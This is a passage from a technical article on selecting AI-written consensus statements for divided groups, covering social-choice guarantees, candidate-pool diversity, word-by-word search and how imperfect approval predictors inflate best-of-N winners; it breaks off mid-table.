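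For the town, suppose the model can only write A, B and C, and the two camps rank them as before. If 25 percent of its drafts are A and the rest are split evenly between B and C, the minority can block A because it prefers the other 75 percent of the drafts. The majority can block B because it prefers both A and C. It can't block C because it prefers only A to C, and A makes up just 25 percent of the drafts, so C wins. But if a change to the prompt raises A's share to 40 percent, the minority loses its veto over A and the majority gains one over C, so A wins. Each group's power therefore depends on what the model tends to write. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the source of the statements has to be broadly acceptable to the voters.

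Their procedure for finding a statement in the core is simple:

1. Draw a large number of statements from the model.
2. Pick a person at random and remove the remaining statement that this person likes least.
3. Repeat step 2 until one statement is left.

They prove that the last statement is very likely to be in the core, within a tolerance of ε, if there are enough drafts. The number needed grows roughly with 1/ε² and doesn't depend on population size. For a tolerance of 0.1 and a 95 percent chance of success, their formula gives about 10,800 drafts.

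Under the same conditions, 30 drafts are enough for a 95 percent chance that at least one of them is in the core. Identifying such a statement takes far more drafts, and Chooi and colleagues prove that no procedure can avoid the 1/ε² growth in the worst case. With 10,800 drafts, the procedure would need about 58 million comparisons between pairs of statements. People could not answer that many questions, so an approval predictor would have to. Because the proof assumes correct answers, the guarantee would then cover people's predicted preferences, and would extend to their real ones only as far as the predictions are right.

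The researchers tested the idea on simulated people. For each of six political topics, GPT-5-mini played 100 personas with different backgrounds, wrote one statement for each persona and ranked all the statements from each persona's point of view. The researchers applied the voting rules to only 20 voters and 20 statements, then calculated the winner's critical ε for the full 100. On abortion, the average critical ε was 0.0008 for a veto rule, 0.0075 for the Borda count, which gives a statement one point for every rival ranked below it, and 0.0108 for the Schulze method. Plurality voting, which counts only first places, averaged 0.0865, worse than the 0.0609 from picking a statement at random.

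As expected, the veto rule does best on a measure based on vetoes. The Schulze method also did very well in absolute terms, since a tolerance of about 1 percent was enough on average to make its winners unblockable. Chooi and colleagues have theoretical concerns about majority rule, but it did little harm in this simulation.

They also had a GPT model write a common-ground statement directly, with varying amounts of information about the voters. The results on abortion depended heavily on who the voters were:

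| Method | Critical ε, mixed voters | Critical ε, conservative voters |
|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| Model knows only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
| Model also sees 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.2313 |
| Model sees 20 statements and how voters ranked them | 0.0030 | 0.1980 |
| Model sees the topic and descriptions of 20 voters | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
| Random existing statement | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

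For a mixed population, a single good draft did nearly as well as the veto rule's choice, but for an all-conservative one, the model did worse than a random choice unless it was given descriptions of the voters. The statements it writes as common ground apparently suit the general population, and a group with different views gains much more from a selection step that uses its own preferences. The gap was smaller on other topics. On healthcare, for instance, the model given only the topic had a critical ε of 0.005 with conservative voters, well below the 0.0428 of a random statement.

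### Finding a range of acceptable positions

In *Probably Approximately Consensus*, Blair, Armstrong and colleagues (2026) look for a range of positions instead of a single text. They assume that opinions on a question lie on one line, such as from unrestricted AI development to a permanent ban, and that each voter approves of everything within one stretch of it. A position's score is the number of voters who approve minus the number who don't. With 100 voters, a position that 70 approve scores 40, and one that 45 approve scores −10. The program samples statements, sorts them along the line, and finds the unbroken run with the highest total score.

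The program adds up scores over all the sampled statements, so it gives more weight to parts of the line that people often talk about. Blair and colleagues want this because a statement that everyone approves of can be trivial. For example, everyone may agree that most early progress in AI came from universities, but this doesn't help much in a debate about whether companies should publish their models.

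The guarantee is that with enough sampled statements, the range is very likely to score almost as well as the best possible one. The formula for the required sample size is extremely conservative. For 100 voters, it requires nearly eight million statements, each judged by every voter, for a 95 percent chance of finding a range within two net votes of the best. In simulations, far smaller samples were usually enough to find a range about as good as the best.

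Asking only some of the voters about each statement quickly made the results worse, and it worked much better to ask every voter only about well-chosen statements. The program looks for one statement that the voter approves, then uses binary search to find both ends of the range the voter approves. With 100,000 sampled statements, this took slightly more than 30 questions per voter. The method assumes that each voter's approved statements form one unbroken range, so it would give wrong results for a voter who likes both extremes and dislikes the middle.

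This score is equivalent to mean approval and does not protect groups. If 70 percent of voters approve of a position that the other 30 percent reject, the position adds 40 points each time it appears. The chosen range could consist entirely of such positions.

### Several statements instead of one

Some disagreements have no good single statement. Generative social choice, a framework by Sara Fish and colleagues, produces a slate, which is a set of statements that each represent a different part of the population. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, explain its guarantee, called balanced justified representation. For 100 people and five statements, the framework assigns 20 people to each statement and guarantees that no group of 20 is overlooked. A group would be overlooked if all 20 people would rate some possible statement at or above a certain level, say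 5 out of 6, but each had been assigned a statement they rate below that level.

The original procedure generates a statement that 20 people like as much as possible, assigns it to the 20 who like it most, sets them aside, and repeats this with the rest. The proof assumes a perfect predictor and a writing model that always finds the best possible statement. In a pilot with hundreds of participants, the procedure produced five statements on how far chatbots should adapt to their users. But Revel and Pénigaud point out that participants liked these about as much as statements that a language model wrote without the procedure.

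Boehmer and colleagues extended the method in PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine), where the operator sets a total number of words instead of a number of statements. Each person controls an equal share of the words. With 80 people and 160 words, a 20-word statement needs ten supporters. The program begins by requiring very high predicted approval and tries long statements before short ones. When a statement has enough supporters to cover its length, the program adds it to the slate and sets those people aside. If no statement of any length has enough supporters, the program lowers the required approval and tries again.

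The balance matters when one view is much more common than another. If nine people hold an opinion and one person holds the opposite, a slate with one sentence for each opinion would cover everyone but give a misleading picture of how common each one is. The balanced guarantee gives the nine people nine tenths of the words.

The researchers also worked out how model errors weaken the guarantee. Suppose that the predictor is never off by more than one point on the six-point scale, and that the writing model's statements always get at least 80 percent as many supporters as the best possible ones. The guarantee then protects only groups at least 25 percent larger than before, and only against shortfalls of more than two points. That is a large gap on a six-point scale, but the researchers prove that no procedure can guarantee a smaller one with a predictor this inaccurate. PROSE uses GPT-4o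 both to write and to predict, and GPT-4o's errors have no known limit, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the real system.

To check the predictions, Boehmer and colleagues used a Polis discussion about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. For each of 51 participants who had cast enough votes, they compared the predicted scores of five comments the person had supported with those of five the person had opposed. For 84 percent of these people, the supported comments had a higher average score. This is clearly better than guessing, but the test is easy because averaging over five comments hides errors on individual comments.

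In the main experiment, PROSE wrote a 164-word slate for 41 Bowling Green participants, based on their comments. GPT-4o, using a separate prompt, rated how well each person's assigned statement matched their views, from 1 to 6. PROSE averaged 3.54, compared with 3.06 for GPT-4o when it wrote a slate in one go from the same comments and 2.54 when it knew only the topic. PROSE also had the highest average on three sets of drug reviews, although on one set its lead over two of the four alternatives was not statistically significant. No participants rated these slates, and a GPT-4o judge may make some of the same errors as a GPT-4o predictor.

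The slate is less impressive than its score. It has 19 very short statements, six of them about traffic and three about internet access, and one reads "Fund arts education now." Boehmer and colleagues explain that a detailed statement often just misses the required level of approval. The program then adds a shorter statement that appeals to some of the same people and sets those people aside, which leaves the detailed statement with too few supporters. A city official might well find the slate that GPT-4o wrote in one go more useful, since its ten longer statements make more specific proposals, such as a roundabout at a particular park.

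A slate of statements makes sense when the aim is to show what a population thinks, including where it disagrees. It is also more honest when even the best single statement has low approval in one of the groups, because publishing that statement as a consensus would hide the disagreement. But each statement in a slate only needs the approval of the people assigned to it, and everyone else may hate it. When people have to act on one shared text, or there is only room for one, as under a post on X, the search has to find a single statement with approval across the groups.

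## Building the pool of candidates

A search can only select a statement that is already in the pool, so the pool limits what even a perfect judge can achieve. For independent drafts on a bell curve, the winner is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean with 4 drafts, 1.77 with 16 and 2.51 with 100. What that means in actual approval depends on how much the drafts differ:

expected approval of the winner = average approval of the drafts + multiplier × standard deviation

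Suppose the average draft has 60 percent approval. With a perfect judge, the winner's expected approval would be:

| Pool | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of 4 points | 64.1 | 67.1 | 70.0 |
| Standard deviation of 6 points | 66.2 | 70.6 | 75.1 |
| Standard deviation of 6 points, average 3 points lower | 63.2 | 67.6 | 72.1 |

With 16 drafts, widening the spread from 4 to 6 points helps slightly more than adding another 84 drafts. The last row is the more realistic case, because most ways of making drafts more varied also make the average draft worse. The net effect is harmful with 4 drafts, roughly neutral with 16, and clearly beneficial with 100.

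Near-duplicates add very little. If the quality of any two drafts has a correlation of 0.75, the expected gain from picking the best draft falls by half (the square root of 1 − 0.75 is 0.5). The best of a hundred such drafts is expected to be 1.25 standard deviations above average, slightly less than the best of six independent ones.

### The kind of variety that helps

The pool needs drafts that make different trade-offs between the groups, like statements A, B and C in the town example. If two drafts differ in wording but each person gives both the same rating, including the second doesn't help the search.

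In *Vector Policy Optimization*, Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to produce this kind of variety. The model writes several answers in one go, and the method scores each on several components. It then draws random weights for the components, finds the best answer under each weighting, and rewards the model for the average of these best scores. A set of identical answers does well under only a few weightings, so the model learns to write answers with different strengths.

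One of their tests was a reading task in which the model had to cite the right paragraphs and answer a question. A conventionally trained model scored 0.711 with the best of 3 answers and 0.728 with the best of 30, so the 27 extra answers added only 0.017. The model trained for variety rose from 0.742 to 0.832 with the same increase in answers. The untrained model's answers varied even more, but it wasn't competent enough at this task to benefit, and its best of 30 scored only 0.423. In a maze task, however, the untrained model started below the one trained for variety and overtook it by 30 attempts, 0.714 to 0.593.

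The method didn't help on a set of general chat questions, where the five component scores mostly rose and fell together. With divided groups, the components would be each group's ratings, which disagree by definition. Writing consensus statements is therefore a promising use of the method, but Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues did not test it.

They measure variety by averaging the distance between two answers' lists of component scores over all pairs. An operator could easily do the same with each candidate's row of predicted ratings, and would see right away if a hundred drafts amounted to only five distinct ones.

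### Ways to get different drafts

The easiest way to get more varied candidates is to raise the temperature. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) attributes part of the benefit of a higher temperature in best-of-N to fewer repeated answers, and recommends raising it for hard problems when there is enough computing power for many samples. But a higher temperature also lowers quality. In *SIMPLEMIX* (2025), a reward model gave lower scores to a Llama model's responses as the temperature rose from 0.7 to 2 and 3. An operator could also mix temperatures within one pool, but *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) finds that this is usually only modestly better than a single temperature tuned to the number of samples. Most of this evidence comes from problems with a correct answer. With consensus statements, a higher temperature probably changes the phrasing more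 than the position.

*SIMPLEMIX* also tried a prompt that asks for a response different from all the previous ones, for example in tone, strategy or judgment. This is more direct, since the model has its earlier responses in context, but that may not be enough. When Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues trained a model to write several answers in one go and scored them all by the same fixed formula, its score on the reading task rose only from 0.599 with 3 answers to 0.633 with 30.

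Changing the input affects the content more reliably. Supernotes varies which notes are included and their order, but three notes allow at most 15 different inputs, so a hundred candidates would include about seven per input. De and colleagues had people compare the selected note with a random candidate for the same post. The selected note won 59.1 percent of the time when both came from the same notes and 62.4 percent when they came from different ones. The difference is well within the margin of error, so it isn't clear how much the varied inputs added. Leaving out input is also riskier for consensus statements than for fact-checks, because people tend to agree less with a statement that ignored their opinion.

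Using several writing models brings in points that one model would miss. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) measured this for research questions, where the council merged three models' answers into one. Judges checked the texts against a list of criteria:

| Models whose answer met the criterion | Number of criteria | Share met by the merged answer |
|---|---|---|
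| 3 | 1,585 | 99.1% |
| 2 | 582 | 85.7% |
| 1 | 419 | 51.1% |
| 0 | 933 | 2.3% |

The merged answer almost never made a point that none of the models had made. The reason to use several models is that 419 criteria were each met by just one model, but merging lost about half of these. Selecting a whole text avoids losing points through merging, but it discards everything that only the rejected texts contained.

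Another option is to sort the participants into groups and write a draft for each group. Boehmer and colleagues found that GPT-4o was bad at identifying people with similar opinions, so PROSE uses ordinary clustering software for this and GPT-4o only to write the statements. The software compares people by embeddings of what they wrote and by their predicted agreement with 50 short statements. It forms groups by several methods, such as picking a person at random and adding that person's nearest neighbours. PROSE also keeps earlier statements in the pool, since a statement that lost in one round may win later.

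PROSE produces a slate of statements, so a draft that suits one group is useful as it stands. A search for a single statement would more likely need drafts that start from one group's position and make concessions to the others. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues similarly suggest that the pool as a whole should reflect the balance of opinion in the group, while individual candidates offer different compromises and may lean towards one side. The Habermas Machine had no special mechanism for this and only prevented exact duplicates.

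People can write candidates too. With a perfect judge, an extra candidate can't make the result worse, and human writers may think of different arguments. Gudiño-Rosero's thesis, described below, includes an example from Switzerland, where the party Die Mitte opposed a proposed climate fund. The party's press release and an AI-written statement both included arguments about the debt brake, taxes and existing climate spending, but only the press release included spending on biodiversity and only the AI statement included the burden on the cantons.

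Some AI-written candidates are nearly human-written. A later paper by Blair and Larson reproduces three Habermas Machine statements from DeepMind's data, and two of them are close copies of one participant's opinion. The statement on eating meat repeats a participant's paragraph almost word for word, without the "I think".

### Revising after criticism

Criticism can show the writing model what its drafts are missing. This improves the average draft but doesn't necessarily make the drafts more varied. In the compulsory voting session, for example, the revised finalists were nearly identical.

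Direct measurements of candidate pools in consensus tasks are rare. One of the closest is in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), which simulated discussions within six Swiss parties. Gudiño-Rosero built an AI agent for each of 138 lawmakers from their votes and speeches up to 2023. For each party and each of 12 later legislative projects, a separate model wrote four candidate statements based on the agents' positions. The party's agents rated all four and noted what the best-rated one got right, left out or distorted, and the model used these notes to write four new candidates. This went on for five rounds.

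Gudiño-Rosero used voting records to divide each party into factions. A statement covers a faction if the faction's agents give it an average rating of at least 3.75 out of 5. He averaged this coverage over all four candidates before selection, so the result describes the whole pool and not just the winner. After five rounds, the candidates covered clearly more factions than the party's own press release in 47 of 62 comparisons. This advantage was most common for Die Mitte and the Liberals, at 9 of 10 comparisons each, and least common for the small Evangelical People's Party, at 3 of 7.

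The raters were simulated agents, and their ratings of press releases matched ratings based on the same lawmakers' speeches only moderately well, with correlations of 0.68 for the Social Democrats, 0.54 for the Greens and 0.43 for the Liberals. Press releases also have purposes other than representing every faction.

Average coverage doesn't measure variety, either. With two factions, a pool of four candidates has an average coverage of 50 percent whether all four satisfy the same faction or two satisfy each. The second pool gives the search a real choice. All four candidates in a round came from the same prompt and differed only through random sampling, so they may well have been similar. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) gives another reason to measure variety separately. It cites evidence that AI agents become more alike during a debate even when their prompts give them different personas,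 so their agreement may only mean that they never really differed.

### Searching word by word

All these methods generate complete texts and then compare them. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, instead search while generating the text. They treat writing as a Markov decision process, a standard model for a series of choices. The state is the text so far, each possible next token is an action, and choosing a token adds it to the text.

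A language model prompted with a participant's opinion represents that participant. The higher the probability this model gives to a token, the better the token is supposed to suit the participant. A statement's score is

score = the lowest participant total, where each total is the sum of log(probability of each token)

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the probabilities. The search therefore looks for the statement with the highest probability under the model of the least satisfied participant.

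Choosing the best token at each step can lead to vague text. Suppose a supporter and an opponent of a car ban are writing a joint statement, and treat each phrase as one step:

| Text | Supporter | Opponent | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Consider" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| "Ban cars" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "Consider" + "the options" | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.06 |
| "Ban cars" + "on Sundays only" | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.09 |

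"Consider" scores higher after one step, but after two, the opponent's model has processed the qualification and the more specific proposal comes out ahead. Finite lookahead therefore tries every continuation up to a fixed length, adds only the first token of the best one, and repeats. With two options per token and a depth of four, it compares 16 continuations at each step. Beam search instead keeps a few promising partial texts (four in the main experiment), extends each by one token, and again keeps the best four.

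Blair and Larson tested both on three questions from the Habermas Machine data. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. A perplexity of 4 corresponds to a typical token probability of one in four. For each statement, they took the highest perplexity among the participants' models. This maximum averaged 2.87 for beam search, 4.18 for lookahead, 6.35 for best-of-4, 9.67 for a prompted version of the Habermas Machine, and 15.69 for DeepMind's original statements. But the two search methods directly optimize the probabilities used to compute perplexity, and the Habermas Machine does not.

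Further experiments in the appendix, with five questions and the model Gemma 2 9B as the writer, are less favourable to word-by-word search:

| Method | Perplexity, Gemma | Perplexity, Llama | Worst rank, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-50 | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Best-of-5 | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Beam search | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Lookahead | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |

Lower is better in every column. For the last column, GPT-4.1 ranked six statements on behalf of each participant. Best-of-50 came first on all three measures. Beam search was close behind when Gemma scored its own text, but did worse than even best-of-5 when Llama scored it, so some of its advantage was specific to Gemma. Keeping eight partial texts instead of four made all three results worse, probably because the best partial texts don't always become the best complete ones. Best-of-N stopped improving after about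 20 drafts.

The bigger problem is that these probabilities may not measure agreement. Blair and Larson tested this with 42 people who had written about abortion and rated five statements each. The correlation between the model's probabilities and the ratings rose as the model was given more of a person's text, but remained fairly low even with all of it. They also showed that a prompt affects the tokens it is relevant to. For example, telling the model that it was morning mainly changed its preference between "pancakes" and "spaghetti". Word-by-word search depends on this, but it is far easier than predicting whether someone will accept a political compromise.

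In one example, five participants were asked whether we live in a golden age of democracy. Two said yes, and a third said that most Western countries were doing comparatively well. Beam search produced a statement that begins "We are not living in a golden age of democracy". It had the best average perplexity of any method's statement on this question, but it contradicts two of the people it is supposed to represent.

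Blair and Larson prove a fairness guarantee for a lottery that draws a statement at random, but not for choosing a single statement. The lottery's probabilities maximize the product of everyone's expected satisfaction. As a result, if 30 percent of the people controlled 30 percent of the probability, they couldn't use it to make any of their members better off without making another member worse off. Calculating the lottery requires a list of all possible statements, and 50 tokens with two options each already give more than a million billion. Grouping tokens into larger chunks shortens the list, but Blair and Larson prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if the omitted statements include the one everybody likes.

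### Filters and prompt tuning

Filters make the pool smaller. In Supernotes, invalid links alone ruled out 8 percent of the candidates. If these rejections are unrelated to quality, they barely affect the search, since when 92 of 100 drafts remain, the best is still on average about 2.48 standard deviations above the mean. Losing a draft matters more in a small pool, where going from three drafts to two lowers the expected gain from 0.85 to 0.56 standard deviations.

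When each candidate gets its own score, as in Supernotes, filtering before or after scoring gives the same winner, and the order affects only the amount of computation. Checking links with a simple program takes so little computation that it can be done first. Checks that need a language model can wait until the candidates have scores, and then be run down the ranking until a candidate passes. Under voting methods such as Schulze, removing a losing candidate can occasionally change the winner, so the filters should come first.

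A penalty can replace a filter when the fault is a matter of degree. Boehmer and colleagues noticed that language models gave high ratings to short, generic statements. PROSE therefore predicts two scores from 1 to 6, one for agreement and one for how many of the person's specific points the statement includes, and combines them:

final score = agreement − (6 − specificity) / 5

A vague statement with an agreement of 5.5 and a specificity of 1 scores 4.5. A detailed one with 5.0 on both scores 4.8, so it ranks higher.

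Tuning the prompt to raise the predictor's scores is a hidden round of selection. De and colleagues tuned their prompt this way and concluded that it was important to describe Community Notes precisely, ask for a note that would convince diverse raters, define the principles of good fact-checking, and include the raters' tags. These instructions are sensible, but the predicted scores don't measure how much each one raises approval among real people.

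Part of the apparent improvement from tuning is luck. If ten templates are equally good, the best-looking one will on average appear 1.54 standard errors better than it is. Testing on more posts reduces this error, but not the effect of a systematic bias. If the predictor overrates a certain tone, the template that produces this tone will win however many posts the operator uses, and the search will then have no candidates without it. The operator could catch this inexpensively by having people rate a few notes from each of the leading templates before generating the full pool.

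## How far to search before the predictor misleads

The gains from a larger pool in the previous section assume that the approval predictor makes no errors. Real predictors do, so the draft with the highest score usually scores well partly because it is good and partly because the predictor overestimated it.

### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose the drafts' true approval follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the predictor adds an independent error with the same standard deviation:

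predicted approval = true approval + error

The variances of independent quantities add up, so predicted approval has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. With the multiplier of 1.77 for the best of 16, the winner's predicted score is 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50 above average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of this lead is real:

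true lead = predicted lead × variance of true approval / (variance of true approval + variance of error)

The fraction of the winner's predicted lead that is real equals the predictor's reliability. Here the reliability is one half, so the winner's true approval is only 1.25 above average. The best of 100 statements has a predicted lead of 3.55 and a true lead of 1.77.

For the earlier pool with an average approval of 60 percent and a standard deviation of 6 points, this gives:

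| Drafts | Predicted approval of the winner | True approval | True approval with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 4 | 68.7 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| 16 | 75.0 | 67.5 | 70.6 |
| 100 | 81.3 | 70.6 | 75.1 |

More search still helps, but choosing among 100 drafts with this predictor gives a result only as good as choosing among 16 with a perfect judge. The predictor also overestimates the chosen draft's approval by more as the search grows, from 7.5 points with 16 drafts to nearly 11 with 100. This error is harmless if the operator only wants the best available draft, but it matters if the operator compares the score with a fixed threshold, such as the intercept of 0.40 for Helpful status.

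Some errors affect every draft on a question equally. For example, a predictor might overestimate approval for any note on vaccines. Such an error doesn't change which draft wins, but the winner's predicted approval is off by the full amount, and generating more drafts won't reveal it.

Statisticians call the inflation of the best score the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured it in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a new version if it scored better on a small set of test questions. The final score exceeded the accuracy on questions the loop had never used by 13 to 20 points with 16 test questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. They also estimated the reliability from the scores, by checking how much more the candidates differed than noise alone would explain. With 16 questions, multiplying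 the winners' leads by this estimate reduced the average overstatement from 5.0 points to 0.6.

### When more search makes the choice worse

With independent bell-curve errors, a higher score always means higher expected approval, so extra drafts can't hurt. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out what happens with other kinds of error when true quality has an upper limit, as an approval rate does:

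| Type of error | True quality of the winner as N grows |
|---|---|
| Bell curve | Keeps rising towards the best possible |
| Laplace (large errors more common) | Rises, then levels off |
| Heavy-tailed (very large errors fairly common) | Can rise at first, but returns to that of a random draft |
| Bell curve, with the largest errors on bad drafts | Can fall below that of a random draft |

With heavy-tailed errors, an extremely high score is much more likely to come from a huge error than from an excellent draft, so it no longer contains information about quality. When bad drafts have the most scattered scores, they will have the highest scores in a large pool. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for tasks with right and wrong answers. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed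 Rewards* (2026) offers some reassurance for moderately heavy tails. The reward that best-of-N can reach then grows only as a power of ln N, which avoids the severe collapse that can happen when developers train a model on the score.

A flaw shared by many high-scoring drafts has an effect similar to that of a heavy tail. Suppose the predictor is perfect except on the 2 percent of drafts that contain a certain kind of wording. It predicts 90 percent approval for those drafts, but their real approval is 45 percent. The other drafts still average 60 percent, with a standard deviation of 6 points, so a flawed draft scores highest whenever the pool contains one.

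| Drafts | Chance of a flawed winner | Predicted approval | True approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 60.6 | 59.7 |
| 4 | 8% | 68.0 | 64.5 |
| 8 | 15% | 71.7 | 65.0 |
| 16 | 28% | 76.0 | 63.5 |
| 100 | 87% | 88.0 | 49.0 |

True approval is highest when the statement is selected from around eight drafts. When it is selected from a hundred, its true approval is eleven points lower than that of a single unselected draft, even though its predicted score is higher than with fewer drafts.

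An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss this blind spot, because it affects only one draft in fifty. Gui and colleagues point out that with 64 drafts, about half of the winners come from the top 1 percent of the predictor's ranking, whereas the usual tests average over the whole ranking. In one of their simulations, extra search did harm even though the predictor's ranking accuracy was 83 percent. The Supernotes predictor's AUC of 0.85 is therefore weak evidence about how it performs on the best of a hundred candidates.

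Failures of this kind seem to be uncommon on real data. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, the responses in the top eighth of the ranking were worse than average, and all six were on the same programming task. One model's accuracy peaked with two responses and was 6 percentage points lower with 32. Any search reduced accuracy for three others, by as much as 17 points. The results are encouraging, but a consensus statement has no correct answer to check the predictor against, and nobody has run the same test on one.

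The format of the input can matter too. In another of their experiments, a reward model scored the same maths answers in two ways. When it saw the question with each answer, searching through more answers did no clear harm, up to 256. When it saw the answer alone, accuracy peaked at 4 answers and was 6 points lower at 256. Hiding the question while keeping the original chat format did not reproduce the drop, so the missing question can't be the whole explanation. An operator should test the predictor on the exact format the search will use.

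### Search pressure and the amount of rating data

Gao and colleagues compared searches of different sizes with a measure of search pressure:

search pressure = ln N − (N − 1)/N

Selection pressure can be measured as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the selected texts and the model's ordinary output, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. The calculated value is 0.64 for 4 drafts, 1.84 for 16, 3.62 for 100 and about 10 for 60,000. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, describe these values as upper bounds. If many drafts are duplicates, the actual divergence is lower.

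In 2022, human ratings were too expensive for an experiment of the size Gao and colleagues wanted, so a large reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. They trained smaller models on its judgements, used them to select texts, and checked the winners against the large model. With d for the square root of the search pressure, the true gain followed the curve

true gain = d × (α − β × d)

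where α and β depend on the predictor. They chose this curve on the basis of searches with up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The gain is greatest at d = α/(2β). If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the peak is at d = 2, or about 147 drafts. But 16 drafts provide 90 percent of the maximum gain, because the curve is flat near the top, so stopping well before the peak sacrifices little. In these experiments, a better writing model gained less from selection because its drafts were better to begin with, but true quality peaked at almost the same search pressure.

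Gao and colleagues found that predictors trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, but they found no neat rule for how the amount of data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one:

greatest possible gain ∝ √(the smaller of ln M and search pressure)

Here M is the number of comparisons in the training data that are relevant to the new question. Once search pressure exceeds ln M, more drafts no longer raise the ceiling. Search pressure is roughly ln N − 1 for N drafts, so the useful number of drafts grows about in proportion to M. A 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises the ceiling itself by only about 40 percent.

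The test used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human raters and up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts. For the smallest predictor, the square root of ln M explained 99 percent of the variation in the best achievable gain, compared with 57 percent for M itself. Plain ln M fitted almost as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, show that how well best-of-N uses an imperfect predictor depends on the measure of success. Earlier theory had suggested that it was a poor method, but judged by win rate, meaning how often the selected text beats an ordinary draft, it is about as good as any method can be if N is well chosen. It can still fail if N is too large. Their proof assumes a single true ranking of the texts. Divided groups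 have no such ranking until an aggregation rule combines their ratings, and the errors that matter are those in the combined score.

### Two groups and one thin set of ratings

Scoring each draft by its predicted approval in the less satisfied group creates two opposite errors. Suppose every draft has a true approval of 60 percent in both groups, and the predictor makes independent errors with a standard deviation of 6 points for each group. For a single draft, the lower of the two predictions averages 56.6 percent, because taking the lower one favors negative errors. But the best of 16 drafts has a predicted lower score of about 65 percent, even though all 16 are equally good.

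The groups rarely have equal data. In most disputes over a draft, one group is also clearly harder to please, and the lower score is then always that group's score. Take a majority that gives most drafts about 85 percent approval and a minority that averages 40, with a true standard deviation of 6 points. Selecting the best of 16 gives the following results for the minority:

| Standard deviation of the predictor's error for the minority | Predicted minority approval | True minority approval |
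|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 63.7 | 44.7 |
| 6 points | 55.0 | 47.5 |
| 3 points | 51.8 | 49.5 |
| 0 points | 50.6 | 50.6 |

In the first row, the operator believes that most of the minority supports the statement, but most of them reject it. More ratings from the majority would not change any number in this table. If the error behaves like ordinary sampling error, each halving of the error takes four times as many minority ratings, and the rule of Aouad and colleagues suggests that progress may be even slower. By that rule, a minority with 1,000 relevant comparisons supports a search only a hundredth as large as a majority with 100,000 does.

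The note intercept has the same weakness, because the errors for both camps count equally in the midpoint, however small one camp is. If the errors are 3 points for one camp and 12 for the other, the second camp accounts for 94 percent of the score's error variance. A plain average across a population split 70 to 30 would have a smaller error, because it gives the minority less weight. Protecting a small group therefore makes the search depend more on the predictions based on the least data.

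Predictors tend to be less accurate for minorities. *PAFO* (2026) explains that a reward model trained on pooled data mostly learns the majority's preferences. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026), a standard system matched the majority's judgements 56 percent of the time and those of two minority groups 40 and 41 percent of the time. Learning each group's preferences separately raised agreement to 73 and 69 percent for the minorities and 64 percent for the majority. *PAFO* instead trains a model on the pooled data and then continues training it on the minority's data alone. Both methods require group labels for the raters during training, so they can't help a minority that nobody has identified.

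### Measuring the curve with real raters

No published study appears to plot N against cross-group approval measured from real people. Bakker and colleagues compared selection from 16 drafts with no selection, and De and colleagues compared the best of 100 candidates with a random one. Each study therefore covers only one increase in N, and the two increases lie on different curves.

The nearest available curve is from Blair and Larson, who also varied N from 1 to 50 in their five-question experiment with Gemma as the writer. The scores are again the highest perplexity among the participants, so lower is better:

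| N | Gemma's score | Llama's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.59 | 11.92 |
| 3 | 11.99 | 9.14 |
| 5 | 9.75 | 7.67 |
| 10 | 9.03 | 7.67 |
| 20 | 6.92 | 7.32 |
| 50 | 7.43 | 7.58 |

More than half of the improvement came from the first three drafts. From N = 1 to N = 50, perplexity fell by 60 percent when measured with Gemma but by only 36 percent when measured with Llama, which suggests that part of the gain on Gemma's own measure was inflation. A prompted version of the Habermas Machine did not clearly improve with more candidates on either measure. The test used only five questions and no human ratings, so it is weak evidence for any particular N.

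An operator could measure the curve without running a separate experiment for each N. People from each group rate every candidate in one pool, and the program then calculates how often each candidate would win if it had drawn only N of them. Gui and colleagues use this method. Here is a small example with four candidates:

| Predictor's ranking | True approval in the lower group | Chance of winning, N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 |
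|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 55 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 60 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
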